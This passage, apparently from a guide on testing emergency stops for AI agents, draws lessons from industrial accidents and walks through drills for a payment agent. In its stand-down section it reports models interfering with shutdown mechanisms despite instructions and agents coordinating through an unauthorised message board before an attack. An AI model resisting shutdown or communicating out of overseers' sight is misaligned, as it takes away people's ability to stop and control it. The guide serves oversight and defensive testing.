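A partial test checks only part of the emergency stop. For example, an engineer might press the button and check that the agent's process ends, but not check whether the bank would still accept a payment. Partial tests are quick and cause little disruption, so owners can run them often. However, the faults they cannot find remain until somebody runs a full test.

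Suppose a monthly partial test can find 80 percent of the faults in the same stop, and a full test once a year finds the rest:

0.1 × (0.8 × 1/12 + 0.2 × 1) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.3%

This is much better than the 5 percent from yearly full tests alone. But if the company runs only partial tests and the other faults go undiscovered for five years, the average over those years is:

0.1 × (0.8 × 1/12 + 0.2 × 5) ÷ 2 ≈ 5.3%

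After 60 successful monthly tests, the company would have had slightly less protection than from one thorough test a year.

Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a partial test failed to reveal a faulty alarm. The alarm was supposed to sound when liquid rose too high in a drum that received overflow from a process unit. Every six months, technicians tested it by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The alarm sounded in these tests but not on the day of the accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found a defect in the float that the rod test had missed. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid itself, which would have tested whether the float rose with it.

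### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon rig and exploded. The well had an emergency stop called a blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed. One valve, the blind shear ram, had blades to cut through the drillpipe and seal the well. Like a dead-man's switch, the ram was supposed to close automatically if the rig's power, communications and hydraulic pressure all failed. Either of two identical control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could close it.

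Both pods had hidden faults. The CSB believes that missing or disconnected wires in the blue pod falsely signalled a loss of power and communications from the rig. The pod therefore switched to battery power and began monitoring the hydraulic pressure, which drained the battery before the day of the accident.

The yellow pod's fault was in the valve that supplied high pressure to the ram. The valve had two coils, so that either could open it if the other failed, but the wiring made their magnetic fields cancel out when both had power, and the valve stayed shut. According to a CSB announcement, this fault and a flat battery in the same pod "fortuitously cancelled each other out" that night. The flat battery probably left one coil without power, and the other opened the valve by itself.

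The ram therefore probably closed, but it didn't seal the well. Pressure had bent the drillpipe so that part of it lay outside the blades. The ram punctured the pipe without cutting all the way through, and oil began to flow again a few minutes after another valve had stopped the flow. The CSB considers this sequence the most likely but could not rule out every alternative, and its account contradicts some earlier investigations.

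Before the accident, neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required tests of the automatic system. Crews tested the ram weekly, but they could do this with a low-pressure control, while the emergency system used a high-pressure one. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that with such systems "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed".

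The manufacturer had a factory test that would have exposed both wiring faults. Each pod contained two electronic modules, and the procedure tested all four separately:

1. Cut the power and communications, and check for 30 seconds that nothing happens.
2. Cut the hydraulic pressure, and check that the system activates within 15 seconds.
3. Repeat the test with the hydraulic pressure cut first.

These steps check both that the system activates and that it stays off when it should. The CSB concluded that the blue pod would have activated too early. The yellow pod's valve would have failed a simpler check. The instructions for rebuilding such valves included powering both coils together, as the emergency system would. The valve would have opened with either coil alone but stayed shut with both. The CSB found no record that anyone had run this check.

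By 2014, US rules required crews to test the automatic system, but the CSB warned that a system with the same faults could still pass. Either pod can close the ram, so a test of the whole system doesn't show whether one pod works or both do. With fresh batteries, the Deepwater Horizon's preventer could have passed despite its faulty wiring. An owner with two ways to stop a payment agent likewise has to disable each in turn and test the other, or one may be broken for years without anyone knowing.

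Changes to the rest of the system can also make an earlier test irrelevant. For most of the drilling at this well, the crew used a thicker pipe than the one in place on the day of the accident, and the ram could not reliably cut the thicker pipe. The ram had cut such a pipe once, in 2003, but the CSB did not accept one success as proof of reliability. The crew had a two-step method for the thicker pipe, but the automatic system could not carry it out.

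### Starship, April 2023

The emergency stop on SpaceX's Starship rocket also operated but did not produce a safe state in time. On a flight from Texas on 20 April 2023, the rocket left its expected path and its automatic safety system issued the command to destroy it. The FAA (2023) wrote to SpaceX that the rocket broke up "after an unexpected delay".

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds, Foust reports in *Starship after the dust settles*. SpaceX said that all the detonators had fired as expected, according to Jonathan O'Callaghan in the magazine *Aerospace America*. The charges were supposed to tear open the tanks and ignite the propellant almost at once, but the rocket tumbled on in one piece. Musk said that the rocket needed more detonation cord, and that the denser air lower down had probably helped to break it up. SpaceX and the FAA had not published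 a full explanation when O'Callaghan wrote.

A test that checked only whether the detonators fired on command would have counted this stop as a success. Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that a human operator takes three to five seconds to decide to end a flight, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. The automatic system may have saved those few seconds, but the rocket then took 40 seconds to break up. The test has to run until the hazard is over, which for a payment agent means until the bank accepts no more payments from it.

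The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico and the delay hurt nobody, though a rocket heading towards a town could have done great harm in 40 seconds. SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. Before allowing another launch, the FAA required evidence that SpaceX had carried out the relevant ones. Payload reports that SpaceX tested an upgraded termination system on a booster on the ground. Such a test is much closer to the real task than confirming that detonators fire, though it can't reproduce every condition of flight.

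### Stand-down drills for AI agents

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed in November 2026 that organisations give AI agents no access to their systems until a stand-down drill has shown that the agents stop. In the drill, somebody tells the agents to stand down, and the organisation checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The proposal is aimed mainly at national security and critical infrastructure.

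The drill must test the agents together. In OpenAI's July incident, agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board before the attack on Hugging Face. Tests of one agent at a time could not have revealed what they would do in a group. A group may also be harder to stop for more ordinary reasons. For example, if somebody stops a purchasing agent, the delivery agent that works with it may restart it to ask why its messages have stopped.

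Checking whether agents can still reach any system is more useful than checking whether they obey an order to stop, though the proposal sometimes describes obedience as the aim. An agent that doesn't obey could still be harmless if its tools no longer work.

Requiring a drill before an agent gets access is difficult in practice, because the stop then has nothing to cut off. The organisation can hold the drill on a copy of its systems, with the same kinds of credentials and tools. It should then repeat the drill on the real systems with very low limits, because the copy may lack a connection that somebody added to the real ones and forgot.

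Agents may also behave differently in an emergency than in the drill. Kelly cites experiments by Palisade Research, which ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of trials, even though they had been told not to. The models were less likely to comply when that instruction was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message. Those models are now old, and their results differed greatly. But if moving an instruction can change whether an agent allows a shutdown, a drill with one set of instructions is weak evidence of how the agent will behave with another.

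An owner can partly avoid this problem by replacing the agent in some drills with a worst-case script that ignores every request to stop, starts copies of itself, tries old credentials and sends payments as fast as it can. A stop outside the agent should work just as well against the script. These drills still test only the tricks that the script's author thought of, so passing them doesn't show that people could stop a system designed to evade them. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could.

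### What developers and organisations report

Owners who buy an agent need to know what stop comes with it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others could run by themselves but had no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which gives an operator with one faulty agent a reason to hesitate.

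Fewer of the agents had evidence of safety than had a stop button. For 25 of the 30, Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about tests by outsiders. They relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents, so an agent may have a stop even if they found no record of one, and a documented stop may not work. The researchers invited every company to correct its entry, but only four made substantive comments. Some of the products will have changed since.

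Surveys of organisations that use AI suggest that few test their stops. The most useful comes from ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI security, so it has some interest in the results, but it does not sell kill switches. In its poll of more than 3,400 people, 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32 percent thought they could do it within an hour, and 7 percent thought it would take longer. In Europe, 59 percent did not know and 21 percent said half an hour or less.

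ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 percent of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39 percent did not know whether they had a documented process, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*. These answers describe what individuals know, and an auditor may be unaware of a stop that the organisation's engineers test every week. Those who answered "within an hour" gave an estimate, which the poll did not ask them to demonstrate.

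Companies that sell related products have published a wide range of figures, partly because they asked different questions:

| Sponsor | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer | 230 US bankers | 34% named kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk where their bank was least prepared |
| Writer | Not stated | 35% of organisations cannot shut down a rogue agent |
| Kiteworks | 225 security leaders | 60% lack basic controls to stop a misbehaving agent quickly |
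| Saviynt, with Cybersecurity Insiders | Security leaders | 5% feel confident that they could contain a compromised agent |

American Banker reported the banking survey under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. The 72 percent combines the 34 percent who chose kill switches as the area where their bank is least prepared with the 38 percent who chose reporting AI failures to regulators. Neither answer means that the bank lacks a kill switch or failure reporting, since every bank has some area where it is least prepared. Wondrasek (2026) gives the Writer and Kiteworks figures in *The 35% Problem* and warns that Writer's method is unverified. Kelly, who reports the Saviynt figure, thinks that most of the other 95 percent probably have a kill switch but have never tried it from start to finish.

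### A drill with 100 payments

The owner of the agent that pays 100 invoices can test all seven conditions without risking much money. For the drill, each invoice is for one penny, and the "wrong" bank details lead to an account the company owns. If the bank offers a test service, that is a good place to start. But that service has its own connection and credential, so the owner should finish with penny payments over the real connection.

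Suppose the person on duty orders the stop when 40 payments have not begun, 30 are in the queue, 20 have gone to the bank and 10 have settled. The sender submits 20 payments a minute, or one every three seconds. If the owner has set a limit of five seconds for the fence to close, up to two more payments may get through. The bank should therefore have accepted between 30 and 32. The owner writes down the criteria before the drill:

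| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Orders the stop within two minutes of an unannounced alert | Can't log in, or waits for a manager's permission |
| Time | The bank accepts nothing more than five seconds after the order | Any later payment |
| Paths | The bank receives nothing from a helper agent, a scheduled job or a spare credential | Any payment by another route |
| Failures | The same result with the agent's server frozen, and again with the office network down | The stop needs either one |
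| Safe state | Bank records show 30 to 32 payments accepted, and the company's records show the rest held | The two sets of records disagree |
| Report | The display lists the payments that can no longer be stopped | The display shows only "stopped" |
| Reset | Lifting the fence sends nothing | Any queued payment goes out |
| Recovery | Each invoice ends up paid once to the right account | An invoice is missing or paid twice |

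If the bank's records show 60 payments, the 30 in the queue have probably gone out through a route that the fence doesn't cover, such as a backup sender. The drill has then failed, even if the agent's process ended promptly and the display turned red.

In the drill, recovery takes longer than the stop. Staff delete the queued instructions, which contain the old details, and correct the list. They then pay all 100 invoices properly and return the pennies that went to the wrong account. If 30 payments got through before the stop, the ledger should end with 130 payments and 30 refunds. Any other total means somebody missed an invoice or paid one twice.

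One successful drill doesn't prove much about reliability. Even after twelve passes in a row, the owner can be 95 percent confident only that the stop fails less than about 22 percent of the time, because a stop that fails that often would still pass all twelve drills about once in 20 attempts. Drills are better at finding faults than at proving that none exist, so for stronger assurance the owner also needs to examine what the stop depends on and test its parts separately. A pass applies only to the system as it was that day, so the owner should repeat the drill after changing the model, the framework, the credentials or the list of tools.

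### When testing does harm

A live test interrupts real work, and some tests damage the equipment they check. Cutting a drillpipe can damage the blades of a blind shear ram, so crews normally test the ram with no pipe in it and rely on factory tests to show that it can cut. The Chernobyl accident happened during a test. Stopping an agent that orders medicines could leave a hospital ward without them if the stop is badly planned.

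The cost of interruptions is a good reason to choose the test interval carefully. Suppose each drill stops an agent for ten minutes and costs £200 in delayed work. The stop develops faults at 0.1 a year as before, and the agent needs it once every five years on average. This table adds the yearly cost of drills to the expected loss from emergencies in which the stop turns out to be broken:

| Drills | Yearly cost if a failed stop costs £200,000 | Yearly cost if a failed stop costs £5 million |
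|---|---|---|
| Once a year | £2,200 | £50,200 |
| Every 3 months | £1,300 | £13,300 |
| Every month | About £2,600 | About £6,600 |
| Every week | About £10,400 | About £11,400 |

For the agent with less at stake, monthly drills cost more than they save, and quarterly drills are the cheapest of the four options. Where a failed stop would cost £5 million, monthly drills are clearly worth the interruption.

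Owners can also reduce the harm from each test. They can try the stop on a copy of the system first, then on the live system at a quiet hour with a low spending limit. When they have to halt the agent to install an update, they can use the emergency stop, which adds almost no disruption. But stopping an idle agent is an easy test, so some drills have to take place while the agent is busy. The hospital could hold its drill when extra staff are on duty to order medicines by hand, which would also test the manual procedure.

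A test can also leave the stop disabled. An engineer may bypass the fence to avoid interrupting payments during a check, then forget to restore it. If that happens after 1 test in 100 and nobody notices until the next test, it adds about 1 percentage point to the stop's unavailability, however often the company tests. With monthly tests, that is more than twice the 0.4 percent from ordinary faults. Every test should therefore end with a second person confirming that the stop is connected again.

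Some stops may still seem too dangerous to test on the live system, even at a quiet hour with staff standing by. The owner should then find a gentler stop or reduce what the system is allowed to do, because conditions in an emergency will probably be worse.
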